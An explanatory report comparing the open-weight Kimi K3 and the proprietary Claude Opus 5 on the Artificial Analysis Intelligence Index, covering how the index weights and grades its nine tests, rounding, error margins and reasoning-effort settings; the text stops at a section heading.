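# Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index: how close open-weight models have come to proprietary ones

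## The two models and the comparison between them

Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5 are large language models, programs that take in text or images and write text in reply. Moonshot AI, a Chinese startup, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Anthropic, an American company, released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. Anyone may download K3 and run it on their own hardware, while Opus 5 is available to the public only as a paid service. In August 2026, K3 scored 60 and Opus 5 scored 63 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests, scored out of 100.

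Models that anyone can download had long trailed the best paid services. They had not come this close to the state of the art since Meta's Llama 3 in 2024, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*, a July article in the newsletter The Batch.

### Open-weight and proprietary models

A language model processes text as tokens, short pieces that are often a word or part of a word. K3 and Opus 5 can each take in about a million tokens at once, roughly 1,500 A4 pages. How a model processes tokens depends on its parameters, also called weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 104 billion are active for any one token, according to *Kimi K3*, Artificial Analysis' reference page on the model.

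An open-weight model has trained parameters that others can download and run. The download usually leaves out the training data and the full training code, so outsiders can use and modify the model but not rebuild it from scratch. A proprietary (or closed) model stays on computers that its maker or a licensed partner controls, and customers send it requests over the internet.

By December 2026 eleven services offered access to K3, and because its weights are open, a company with enough hardware could run the model itself. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* lists Anthropic, Amazon and Google as the sellers of Opus 5. It gives no parameter count for Opus 5, so outsiders cannot compare the two models' sizes.

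K3 launched without open weights, and customers could at first use it only through Moonshot's own apps and paid service. In the launch post on its Kimi website, Moonshot promised to release the full weights by 27 July and conceded that K3 still trailed two proprietary models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 shockwave Chinese dominate open frontier models* (2026), dated 22 July, classed K3 as an open-weight model that had been announced but not yet released. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, according to Cross (2026) in *Moonshot AI Kimi K3 Scores 57 on Intelligence Index*. They are now on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, under a licence that restricts some commercial uses.

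### Reasoning effort and agents

K3 and Opus 5 are both reasoning models, which write out intermediate work before they answer. The reasoning effort setting controls how much of this work a model does. Opus 5 has five levels: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. K3 started with only max, and Artificial Analysis added a separate entry for its low setting on 30 July.

The effort setting has a large effect on a model's score. On version 4.3.2 of the index, which is later than the version used for the 60 and the 63, Opus 5 scored 39 at low effort, 45 at medium, 48 at high, 50 at xhigh and 51 at max. K3 at max effort scored 44 on the same version, one point below Opus 5 at medium. Higher effort also costs customers more, because they pay by the token and the models produce more tokens. On one of the index's tests of office work, Opus 5 produced around eight times as many tokens at max as at low.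 The 60 and the 63 are both scores at max effort, which most people don't use most of the time.

Several of the tests treat the model as an agent, which works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a terminal or a browser and checking the result of each step before taking the next. The harness is the software that supplies the tools and instructions and sets the limits. Some tasks take many turns. On AA-Briefcase, a test built from office projects with thousands of source files, Opus 5 averaged about 103 turns per task, and Grok 4.6, from Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, averaged about 53. An agent's score therefore reflects planning and recovery from mistakes as well as knowledge, and it depends to some degree on the harness. Artificial Analysis runs its office-work tests in its own harness, Stirrup, whose code is public.

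### The firm behind the index

Artificial Analysis is a private company that tests AI models and the services that host them. Journalists and buyers cite it mainly because it runs the tests itself rather than just collecting the scores that developers report. Counterpoint Research calls the Intelligence Index the most popular index of language-model performance. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, treats the firm as the third-party check on Moonshot's own numbers.

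Artificial Analysis has ties to the industry it measures. Andrew Ng, the AI researcher behind the newsletter The Batch, has invested in the firm, as the newsletter disclosed in *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The firm also works with developers before their launches. Its article of 24 July, *Opus 5* (2026), states that the firm helped Anthropic evaluate the model before release. Neither tie is evidence of a biased score, but "independent" here means only that the firm does its own measuring.

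Artificial Analysis ran the index on Opus 5 with a fallback enabled, so Anthropic's service could pass requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The score therefore describes Opus 5 as Anthropic sells it, including any responses from the older model. K3's first score also came from a service, because its weights had not yet been released.

### Where the 60 and the 63 come from

On 17 July, the day after K3's launch, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 57 on version 4.1 of the index. K3 ranked third overall, ahead of the previous best open-weight model, GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, which scored 51. A week later, Opus 5 scored 61 on the same version, so the gap between the two models was initially four points, one point wider than it is now.

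On 6 August the firm moved to version 4.1.1, which it described as a patch. It kept the same nine tests but switched to a newer model to grade three of them, and it corrected tasks and improved the grading procedure in a fourth. In the announcement, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Opus 5 first, with a score of 63.

The source for K3's score of 60 is less direct. It is a mid-August post by Artificial Analysis about another model, GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. The news aggregator Techmeme copied the post under the title *Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with max reasoning scores 60*. In it, the firm writes that GLM-5.3 "ties Kimi K3 (60)" and lists Opus 5 at 63 and Fable 5 at 62. The firm's own page on K3 now uses later versions of the index, so this post is the closest thing to a first-hand record of the score.

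Other reports from the same weeks are consistent with a score of 60 for Kimi K3. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (12 August 2026) puts Grok 4.6 at 61, "just ahead of Kimi K3". The Batch's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that GLM-5.3 and K3 tied at 60. Artificial Analysis' model page, *GLM-5.3*, confirms that model's score and the index version, 4.1.1. The table lists these August scores beside those from 24 July.

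| Model | Maker | Weights in mid-August 2026 | Version 4.1 (24 July) | Version 4.1.1 (August) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | closed | 61 | 63 |
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | closed | 60 | 62 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | closed | 59 | 61 |
| Grok 4.6 | SpaceXAI | closed | not yet out | 61 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | open | 57 | 60 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | promised | not yet out | 60 |

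When Artificial Analysis announced the patch, it reported that most models had moved by less than a point and that the largest gain, by Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, was 2.7 points. K3's rise from 57 to 60 could still fit within that limit because the published scores are whole numbers. A model that went from 57.4 in July to 59.6 in August would show as 57 and then 60, though it had gained only 2.2 points. K3 would still have been among the biggest gainers. Three other models near the top of the table, Opus 5, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each rose by two whole points, so each must have gained more than one. The firm may instead have run K3 again after July, in which case part of its gain would be unrelated to the patch.

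Rounding also makes the gap uncertain. Scores of 60 and 63 could reflect a true difference of anywhere from just over two points to just under four, and scores of 57 and 61 a difference of just over three to just under five. Because these ranges overlap, the published figures don't show whether K3 gained a little ground on Opus 5 between July and August or none at all.

A second reported three-point gap is easy to confuse with this one. Cross, writing on 16 September, put K3 within three points of the leader, Fable 5, using July scores of 57 and 60 from version 4.1 of the index. The firm had replaced that version twice by the time the article appeared. Under version 4.1.1, K3 was two points behind Fable 5 and three behind Opus 5, so a score from this index is hard to interpret without its date and version.

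### How long the reading lasted

Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.1.1 with version 4.2 on 4 September, after just over four weeks. The new version had harder tasks and gave more weight to tests whose contents are not public. The firm said that the most capable models available to the public had advanced quickly in the preceding weeks and that it wanted to make the index harder to game. The scores of 60 and 63 come from version 4.1.1, so they have not been current since that date.

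Both models were losing their places in the rankings at about the same time. By early September, Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 had overtaken Opus 5, previously the top proprietary model. Artificial Analysis later scored Fable 5.1 at 53 and K3 at 44, while Opus 5 scored 51 on version 4.3.2 of the index. These scores are lower than August's because the tests had become harder.

GLM-5.3 had the same score as K3 in mid-August, but Artificial Analysis still labelled it proprietary because Z.ai had not yet released the weights, so K3 remained the leading open-weight model. Z.ai had found that GLM-5.3 was good at discovering and exploiting software flaws, and held the weights back for about two weeks of safety testing after the launch. Artificial Analysis noted at the time that the two models would share the open-weight lead once Z.ai released the weights, which it had done by late October.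 Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5.5 have since succeeded K3 and Opus 5.

### The size of three points

The median index score among the models that Artificial Analysis grouped with GLM-5.3 in August was 35, so K3 was 25 points above the median and three below the top. Moonshot had gained 13 points between its previous model, Kimi K2.6, and K3. Z.ai gained seven points between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 by training the same network further. Anthropic gained five points from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, and SpaceXAI gained five from Grok 4.5 to Grok 4.6 in little more than a month.

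By these measures, three points is less than the gain from one ordinary product update. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index on 27 October, it reported that the open-weight gap had widened from 3 points to 12. The two figures are not quite comparable, because new models had come out in the meantime and the tests had changed. Even so, the size of the increase makes it unclear what a three-point difference means, and whether it shows that open-weight models had nearly caught up.

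## How the index turns tests into one score

Artificial Analysis converts the results of the nine tests to a common scale from 0 to 100, then takes their weighted average. Version 4.1.1, which produced the scores of 60 and 63, kept the weights that Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced with version 4.1 on 16 June.

One test, AA-Omniscience, enters the sum twice, so the formula has ten terms:

index = 0.20 × GDPval-AA v2 + 0.16 × Terminal-Bench 2.1 + 0.14 × τ³-Banking + 0.12 × Humanity's Last Exam + 0.08 × AA-Omniscience accuracy + 0.08 × SciCode + 0.06 × GPQA Diamond + 0.06 × AA-LCR + 0.06 × CritPt + 0.04 × AA-Omniscience non-hallucination

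| Category | Test | Weight | Size | What decides the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents (34%) | GDPval-AA v2 | 20% | 220 tasks | AI judges compare pairs of submissions |
| | τ³-Banking | 14% | 97 tasks, 5 attempts each | the final state of a bank's database |
| Coding (24%) | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 16% | 89 tasks, 3 attempts each | test programs written for each task |
| | SciCode | 8% | problems split into steps | whether the code for each step works |
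| Scientific reasoning (24%) | Humanity's Last Exam | 12% | 2,158 questions | an AI grader |
| | GPQA Diamond | 6% | 198 questions | a match with the right letter |
| | CritPt | 6% | 70 problems, 5 attempts each | the test authors' grading server |
| General (18%) | AA-Omniscience | 8% and 4% | 6,000 questions | an AI grader |
| | AA-LCR | 6% | 100 questions | an AI grader |

Terminal-Bench is in the coding category, but the model also works as an agent in it. Terminal-Bench and the two tests in the agents category, which all involve long tasks with tools, make up half of the score. The other half comes from questions and short pieces of code.

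### What the tests ask

GDPval-AA v2 has the largest weight. It uses tasks that OpenAI collected from professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years of experience, according to the systems-analysis.ru wiki article *GDPval-AA v2*. A task comes with reference files and requires a finished piece of work, such as a spreadsheet, a slide deck or a diagram. The model can search the web and run code in a sandbox (an isolated computer), and it has up to 250 turns.

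In τ³-Banking, a test developed by the company Sierra, the model acts as a customer support agent for a bank, and a second AI model plays the customer. The agent has to find the relevant rule among about 700 policy documents and then make the right changes to the customer's account. Some of the tools it needs appear only in those documents. The result depends mainly on the final state of the database, such as whether the agent opened a dispute or issued a credit.

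Terminal-Bench 2.1 gives the model a command line and a task in software engineering, system administration, data processing, model training or security. An attempt counts only if it passes every check. In SciCode, the model writes Python code to solve problems in scientific computing, using background notes written by scientists. Each step of a problem is scored separately, so a model can earn credit without solving the whole problem.

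The three science tests differ mostly in difficulty and format. Humanity's Last Exam, from the Center for AI Safety, has expert-level questions in mathematics, the humanities and the natural sciences, and Artificial Analysis uses only the ones without images. GPQA Diamond has four-option multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, chosen because experts got them right and most non-experts got them wrong. Guessing would score about 25. CritPt has unpublished research problems in physics. More than 50 physicists wrote them, and they resemble the warm-up projects a junior graduate student might get, as VentureBeat reported in January. The answers are numbers, formulas or Python functions, so lucky guesses are unlikely.

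AA-Omniscience consists of factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, and the model may decline to answer. AA-LCR tests reasoning over long documents. Each question comes with about 100,000 tokens of material, such as company reports, legal texts or survey results.

### From attempts to percentages

Seven of the nine tests use a plain success rate, known as pass@1:

pass@1 = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / k

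Here k is the number of attempts across all questions and repeats, and each p is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise. Terminal-Bench has 89 tasks with three attempts at each, for a total of 267. A model that passed 200 of them would score 74.9, which would add 12 points to its index score. Repeats make the score steadier but don't give a model extra chances at full credit, so a model that solves a task on one attempt out of three gets a third of the credit.

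Because the tests differ so much in size, a single task counts for more in some than in others. Solving one Terminal-Bench task on every attempt adds 0.18 points to the index, while correctly answering one question from Humanity's Last Exam adds less than 0.006. Three index points therefore equal about 17 Terminal-Bench tasks or about 540 exam questions.

AA-Omniscience contributes an accuracy figure, the share of all questions that a model answers correctly, and a non-hallucination figure, which is 100 minus the hallucination rate. The hallucination rate covers only the questions that the model did not get right, and is the share of them that it answered wrongly instead of declining. In VentureBeat's January figures, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview had an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, so it was wrong on about 40% of all questions. Claude Opus 4.5 had an accuracy of 43% and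 a hallucination rate of 58%. With the weights of version 4.1, Gemini's results would be worth 4.8 index points and Opus 4.5's would be worth 5.1, so declining more often would more than make up for Opus 4.5's eleven-point deficit in accuracy.

### The Elo scale for office work

GDPval-AA v2 has no answer key. A judge, itself an AI model, receives two submissions for the same task without the names of the models behind them, and picks the better one. Artificial Analysis rotates three judges from leading developers. After many such comparisons it calculates the set of ratings that best accounts for the results, using the Elo scale familiar from chess. A difference between two ratings corresponds to an expected win rate:

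expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−difference/400))

Equal ratings imply a win rate of 50%, and a lead of 100 points implies 64%. In May, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 led OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by 121 points, with an implied win rate of about 67%, which matches the formula. The formula uses only the differences between ratings, so the firm has to fix one point on the scale. In version 2 of the test, it set the work of human experts at 1,000.

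Elo ratings run into the thousands, so they need rescaling before they can go into an average. The chart labels on the Artificial Analysis home page in August gave the formula:

GDPval score = (Elo − 500) / 2000

The firm limits the resulting fraction to the range from 0 to 1. On a 100-point scale, a rating of 500 or less becomes 0, the human baseline becomes 25, and a rating of 2,500 or more becomes 100. The test makes up 20% of the index, so every 100 Elo points between 500 and 2,500 are worth one index point.

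At K3's launch, Artificial Analysis gave it a rating of 1,668, which converts to 58.4 on the test and 11.7 points on the index. Claude Fable 5 had 1,760, which converts to 63.0 and 12.6. By the win-rate formula, the judges would prefer Fable 5's work to K3's in 63% of comparisons, but the two models are only 0.9 points apart on the index. If the firm had used a scale from 1,000 to 2,000, the same difference in ratings would count for 1.8 points.

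Ratings also drift when new models join the comparison. Fable 5's rating fell from 1,818 in mid-June to 1,760 a month later, and Opus 4.8's fell from 1,638 to 1,600. To keep the index steady, Artificial Analysis always uses the rating a model had on the day it joined. As a result, the published test scores do not always add up to the published total. Raschka, a machine-learning researcher who keeps an online gallery of language models, warns of this mismatch for version 5 and copies the totals directly from Artificial Analysis. K3 and Opus 5 joined a week apart, so ratings probably drifted little in between.

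### What a lead on one test is worth

A ten-point lead on Terminal-Bench adds 1.6 points to the index, while the same lead on CritPt adds 0.6. To gain a three-point lead on the index from a single test, a model would need to be 19 points ahead on Terminal-Bench, 25 ahead on Humanity's Last Exam or 50 ahead on CritPt. On GDPval it would need a lead of 300 Elo points, which means winning 85% of comparisons.

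Very different test results can produce the same lead on the index. Suppose one model scores three points higher than its rival on every test. It leads the index by three points, and a customer can expect it to be slightly better at most things. Now suppose a model is 15 points ahead on Terminal-Bench (+2.4 index points), 15 ahead on τ³-Banking (+2.1) and 150 Elo points ahead on GDPval (+1.5), but 15 points behind on Humanity's Last Exam (−1.8) and 20 behind on CritPt (−1.2). This model also leads by three points, but its rival would probably suit a physicist better.

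A test's influence on the ranking also depends on how much the models' scores differ. A test with a lower weight can affect the order more than a heavier one if its scores are more spread out. If all the leading models score close to 100 on a test, it adds nearly the same amount to each total and does little to separate them. For this reason, Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, when it introduced version 4.1.

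### How much depends on the graders

AI models grade the tests that make up half of the index's weight: three question-and-answer tests (30% in total) and GDPval (20%). The August patch shows how changing the grader can affect scores.

Before version 4.1.1, three different models checked the answers on Humanity's Last Exam, AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience. Humanity's Last Exam used OpenAI's GPT-4o from August 2024, which was far weaker than the models it was checking. Version 4.1.1 replaced all three with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. Artificial Analysis wrote that it chose Luna for its strong agreement with human judgement, but gave no figure. The update also adopted Sierra's corrected edition of τ³-Banking, because the old grading procedure had made mistakes on runs where the agent recovered after something went wrong.

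These four tests make up 44% of the index, so Muse Spark 1.2's gain of 2.7 points, the largest from the patch, means its scores on them rose by an average of about six points. Nothing in the announcement suggests that Meta had changed the model.

The patch raised the scores of Opus 5 and several other leading models more than those of most models. GLM-5.2 also appears to have risen, from 51 to 53, based on a comparison that the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) posted on 17 August. One likely reason leading models gained more is that they give more correct answers, so a faulty grader has more of them to reject. If a grader rejects one correct answer in twenty, a model that deserves 60 loses three points and a model that deserves 20 loses one. Such errors narrow the gap between strong and weak models, but they distort a comparison between K3 and Opus 5 much less, because both lose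 about the same amount.

The patch left some faults that the firm fixed in September. It corrected the answer keys for 16 of AA-LCR's 100 questions. Each question is worth 0.06 index points, so almost a full point under version 4.1.1 had depended on questions with faulty keys. The firm also raised the time limit for SciCode programs from 60 to 300 seconds, after finding that the old limit failed code that was slow but correct.

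A different concern with GDPval is that its judges must decide which piece of work is better rather than check an answer. According to systems-analysis.ru, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with human experts on these tasks about 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another about 71% of the time. That is close to the human rate, but it applies to OpenAI's grader, not the panel that Artificial Analysis uses. OpenAI also attributed part of one Claude model's success to polished formatting, which may impress an AI judge as easily as a person.

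A judge might also favour models from its own developer. In September, Artificial Analysis updated the GDPval panel "to current model versions", and the new panel included Opus 5 alongside models from OpenAI and Google. The wording suggests that an older Claude model was one of the judges in August. Moonshot had no model on the September panel. However, any such bias would have a limited effect on the index. If the Claude judge picked Opus 5 over K3 ten percentage points more often than it should, Opus 5's overall win rate would be about three percentage points too high, because that judge would decide a third of the comparisons. Between evenly matched models, that equals about 23 Elo points, or a quarter of an index point.

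Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, criticised the new GDPval on its launch day, according to *GDPval AA v2 Benchmark Faces Credibility Questions* (2026), a short item on the news aggregator Blockchain.News. He objected to the AI judges, the use of public questions and the unclear origin of the human baseline. The last objection looks strong given K3's rating. Under the win-rate formula, K3's lead of 668 over the human baseline implies that the judges would prefer its work to an expert's 98 times out of 100. In OpenAI's 2025 study, human graders rated the best model's work as good as the experts' or better on slightly less than half of the tasks. Even though models have improved a great deal since then, 98% is hard to believe for office work. An error in the baseline would matter less for the gap between K3 and Opus 5, because correcting it would move both ratings together.

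### The margin of error

A model that takes the same tests twice will get slightly different scores, because its answers vary by chance. In January, Artificial Analysis estimated a 95% confidence interval of less than ±1% for the index, based on more than ten repeats with certain models, according to VentureBeat. That estimate was for version 4.0, and the announcements of versions 4.1 and 4.1.1 don't give a new one. It may be slightly too low for these later versions, because they give more weight to agent tests, where one early mistake can spoil a whole run.

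If the margin for each score is one full index point in either direction, the margin for the difference between two models is the square root of 1² + 1², or about 1.4 points, because chance affects each score independently. Even if the gap between Opus 5 and K3 is only about two points before rounding, it exceeds that margin, so rounding and chance can't easily explain Opus 5's lead. But K3 and Grok 4.6, which scored 61, could have almost identical true scores.

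This margin covers the variation when a model repeats the same tests, but not the variation from the choice of questions, which matters more on the small tests. If a model could solve 80% of all the tasks that might have gone into Terminal-Bench, its score on the 89 tasks chosen could by chance be up to about eight points too high or too low, at the usual 95% level. That would shift its index score by 1.3 points. Some of this error cancels out when two models face the same tasks, but not all of it, because a task that suits one may not suit the other. Opus 5 was very probably better than K3 on these questions, but it is less certain that it would keep a three-point lead on a new set of the same kind.

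The margin also does not cover mistakes in grading. The August patch moved several leading models' scores by more than the one point the firm had allowed for chance. Epoch AI, a research organisation, publishes lower and upper confidence limits with each model's score on its own composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Artificial Analysis reports confidence intervals for its Elo ratings, but gives each index score as a single whole number.

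### One protocol and chosen weights

The best argument for the index is that one firm runs all the tests in the same way, whereas developers test their own models with the software and settings they prefer. Artificial Analysis gives every model the same prompts. It uses the same temperature, a setting that controls how random the answers are, for all reasoning models unless the developer recommends another. It retries requests that fail for technical reasons up to 30 times. It also publishes its prompts and the names of its graders, so outsiders can find the weaknesses described above. Averaging nine tests limits the effect of a fluke on any one of them.

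Artificial Analysis calls the index a more useful way to compare language models than any other existing metric. It also states that the index "may not apply directly to every use case", and in August it added on its home page that particular tests may be more relevant for particular uses. The index mainly tests English text, and separate benchmarks cover other languages, speech and visual reasoning.

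The weights are the weakest part, because no measurement can show that office work should count for 20% and physics for 6%. In version 4.0 the four categories each counted for 25%. In June, to emphasise agentic tasks, the firm raised their weight to 34% and cut that of general knowledge and long documents to 18%. In October, version 5 returned to four equal categories, with largely different tests. Each choice is defensible, but if the four categories had counted equally, the second imaginary model above would lead by two points instead of three.

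Real models' scores changed by more than that when version 4.1 replaced version 4.0. The table compares the 30 April scores in Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) with the scores Artificial Analysis published for the same models on 16 June.

| Model | Weights | Version 4.0 | Version 4.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 60 | 55 | −5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | closed | 57 | 46 | −11 |
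| Kimi K2.6 | open | 54 | 43 | −11 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | open | 54 | 42 | −12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | open | 52 | 44 | −8 |

Under the new version of the index, Kimi K2.6, K3's predecessor, went from six points behind GPT-5.5 to twelve and dropped below DeepSeek V4 Pro. The new version used harder tests and also weighted them differently, and the table cannot show how much each change contributed. K2.6 stayed exactly three points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so the table does not show a uniform penalty for open-weight models. GPT-5.5 was much better than the others at what the new version measured.

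Artificial Analysis also publishes Capability Indexes, which combine tests differently for fields such as law, healthcare and finance. The engineering index gives 35% of the weight to engineering questions from AA-Omniscience and 30% to Humanity's Last Exam and CritPt together. The corresponding weights in version 4.1.1 of the general index were 12% and 18%. The three-point gap between K3 and Opus 5 could be wider or narrower with the engineering weights, depending on which tests produced it.

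## Where the two models differ, test by test

About 2.9 points of Opus 5's three-point lead over K3 on the index come from two tests, GDPval-AA v2 (office work) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level questions). The differences on the other seven tests were small or cancelled out.

### The scores

The table gives both models' results at max effort. Most of the figures come from Artificial Analysis' July articles and its reference page on K3. Opus 5's exam score comes from Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*, as it stood in August. Two of K3's scores come from Moonshot's model card, the description that accompanies the weights on Hugging Face.

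Artificial Analysis published Opus 5's full breakdown as a chart and wrote out only some of the numbers, so several cells have no figure. Opus 5 scored at most 50.5% on the banking test, because that is the third-best score in Artificial Analysis' *𝜏³-Banking Benchmark* and Opus 5 is not in the top three.

The last column shows the difference between the two scores, multiplied by the test's weight in the index. Artificial Analysis announced that the August patch changed the grader or the tasks on four tests, so scores from before and after the patch can't be compared on those tests. The table gives a lead only where both scores are from before the patch, both are from after it, or the patch didn't change the test.

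| Test | Kimi K3 | Source for K3 | Claude Opus 5 | Source for Opus 5 | Opus 5's lead in index points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | 1,668 Elo | Artificial Analysis, 17 July | 1,861 Elo | Artificial Analysis, 24 July | 1.93 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 46.9% | Artificial Analysis, December | 54.9% | Artificial Analysis, August | 0.96 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 85.0% | Artificial Analysis, December | 89% | Artificial Analysis, 24 July | 0.64 |
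| CritPt | 23.4% | Artificial Analysis, December | about 28.6% | inferred from Fable 5 | 0.31 |
| AA-Omniscience non-hallucination | 49% | Artificial Analysis, 17 July | 50% | Artificial Analysis, 24 July | 0.04 |
| τ³-Banking | 46.0% | Artificial Analysis, December | no figure; at most 50.5% | Artificial Analysis, undated | at most 0.63 |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy | 46% | Artificial Analysis, 17 July | no figure | – | unknown |
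| SciCode | 58.7% | Moonshot, 23 July | no figure | – | unknown |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5% | Artificial Analysis, December | no figure | – | unknown |
| AA-LCR | 74.7% | Moonshot, July | no figure | – | unknown |

The CritPt figure for Opus 5 is inferred from Fable 5's score. Artificial Analysis reported that Opus 5 matched Fable 5 on that test but gave no number, and Moonshot lists Fable 5 at 28.6%.

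K3's ten results in the table give 59.2 under the index formula, but its published score is 60. The difference could come from AA-LCR and AA-Omniscience, because the table uses K3's July results for those tests and the August graders may have given higher scores. Most of K3's rise from 57 to 60 came from Sierra's corrected edition of the banking test. K3 scored 33.4% on that test before the correction, and using that figure lowers the total by about 1.8 points, to 57.4.

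The five rows with scores for both models make up 58% of the index and contribute 3.9 points to Opus 5's overall lead. The published lead in August was three points, but with rounding it could have been just under four. K3 must therefore have been roughly level with Opus 5 at worst on the remaining 42% of the index, and may have averaged as much as four points higher.

### Office work

The largest difference is on GDPval, which accounts for about half of the 3.9 points. Opus 5's rating was 193 points above K3's, and the Elo formula turns that into an expected win rate:

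1 / (1 + 10^(−193/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.329) = 0.75

The AI judges would prefer Opus 5's work on about 165 of the test's 220 tasks and K3's on about 55. The two models' ratings date from different weeks. The index kept K3's first-day rating of 1,668, but that rating had risen to 1,686 by 23 July, according to figures Moonshot copied from Artificial Analysis. With the later rating, Opus 5's lead is 175 points and its expected win rate is 73%.

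When K3 came out, it was 68 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's previous Opus model, so judges would have preferred K3's work about 60% of the time. Eight days later, Opus 5 led K3 by 193 points. It was 114 points ahead of Fable 5, a win rate of 66%, although the two were almost tied on the overall index. Office work is therefore a particular strength of Opus 5, and its lead over K3 here is much larger than the bias that one judge from the Claude family could plausibly add.

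A win rate doesn't show how often either model's work was good enough to use. If both models produce sound spreadsheets but one is laid out more clearly, the judge still picks a winner. A 75% win rate may therefore overstate the practical difference for a customer who only needs adequate work.

### Science and coding

On Humanity's Last Exam, Opus 5 scored eight points higher than K3, which means it answered about 170 more of the 2,158 questions correctly. That difference is too large to attribute to the choice of questions. Moonshot's model card shows a similar weakness in K3 on the full exam, which also includes questions with images. K3 scored 43.5% and Fable 5 scored 53.3%.

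K3 caught up somewhat when Moonshot let the models use tools. It scored 56.0% to Fable 5's 63.0%, which narrowed the gap from ten points to seven. The gap with Opus 4.8 narrowed from six points to two. Part of K3's deficit on the exam may therefore come from missing knowledge, which a search can supply, rather than from weaker reasoning.

The other two leads are less secure. Four points on Terminal-Bench is three or four of the 89 tasks, and five points on CritPt is about the same number of its 70 problems. A new set of tasks could easily erase either lead. Opus 5 also trailed three OpenAI models on CritPt, a physics test, including GPT-5.6 Terra, which is not near the top of the overall ranking.

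GPQA Diamond can hardly separate the leading models. K3 scored 93.5% on the test's science questions, so even a perfect score from Opus 5 would have added only 0.4 index points to the gap.

### Factual knowledge

K3 and Opus 5 guessed at almost the same rate on AA-Omniscience. Of the questions each model did not get right, K3 gave a wrong answer to 51% and Opus 5 to 50%. Since K3 answered 46% of all the questions correctly, it gave a wrong answer to about 28% of them.

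Both models answer more questions correctly than their predecessors, but they also guess more. K3's accuracy was 13 points higher than Kimi K2.6's, and its hallucination rate was 51%, up from 39%. Opus 5's accuracy was seven points higher than Opus 4.8's, and its hallucination rate was 50%, up from 36%. Artificial Analysis noted that Opus 5 still had less factual knowledge than Fable 5, as it expected from a smaller model. It did not give Opus 5's accuracy in writing, so these figures don't show whether K3 or Opus 5 has more factual knowledge.

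### The tests where K3 may have led

Four other tests have no Opus 5 score, so the closest evidence is the scores of other Anthropic models. Moonshot's model card gives results for Opus 4.8, which is older and weaker than Opus 5, and for Fable 5, which is about as strong overall.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ³-Banking, before the August correction | 33.4% | 27.6% | 26.8% |
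| AA-LCR | 74.7% | 67.7% | 70.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | 93.5% | 91.0% | 92.6% |
| SciCode | 58.7% | 53.5% | 60.2% |

K3 beat both Claude models on all of the four tests except SciCode. If Opus 5 had scored the same as Fable 5 on all four, K3 would have made up 1.1 index points, mostly on the banking test, which is close to the amount needed to explain the August totals.

The banking result is the least certain part of this comparison, because the grading mistakes in the old edition may have lowered the scores of Anthropic's models more than K3's. Opus 5's index score rose by more than one point with the patch, and regrading Humanity's Last Exam accounts for only 0.2 of that. Some of the rest probably came from banking. Opus 5 scored at most 50.5% on the corrected test, so it could be up to 4.5 points ahead of K3 or well behind it.

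AA-LCR is better evidence for K3. K3 led Fable 5 by nearly five points, and the test involves working through long documents, which is a common use of these models. But the test is small, and some of its answer keys were faulty.

### What the effort setting does

The comparison at max effort uses K3's default setting but not Opus 5's. Moonshot offers K3 at low, high and max effort. Opus 5 defaults to high, two steps below its maximum, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article in The Batch.

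On version 4.3.2 of the index, Opus 5 led K3 by seven points when both ran at max, but by only four at their default settings. If running at high instead of max also lowered Opus 5's score by three points on version 4.1.1, the two models would have tied at 60 at their default settings.

The effort setting can reverse the result on office work. Artificial Analysis reported that Opus 5's GDPval ratings spanned 407 Elo points across its effort levels. If low effort was at the bottom of this range, Opus 5's rating there was about 1,454. K3 at max effort would then have been 214 points ahead, and judges would have preferred K3's work 77% of the time.

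Extra effort matters much less on questions with short answers. Opus 5 scored 54.4% on Humanity's Last Exam at xhigh effort, half a point less than at max. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model scored 88.3% at high and 90.4% at max on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Effort matters more on long office tasks, perhaps because they give a model more chances to check and improve its work.

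K3 also scores much lower at its low setting. Artificial Analysis listed K3 at low at 34 on version 4.3.2, ten points below K3 at max and five below Opus 5 at low, though the 34 may be estimated rather than measured.

In December, Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* gave that model 44 on version 5 of the index at max effort, and the firm's page on K3 gave 17 at low effort. The 27-point gap therefore combines a difference between models with a difference in effort.

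### Fallback, harness and service

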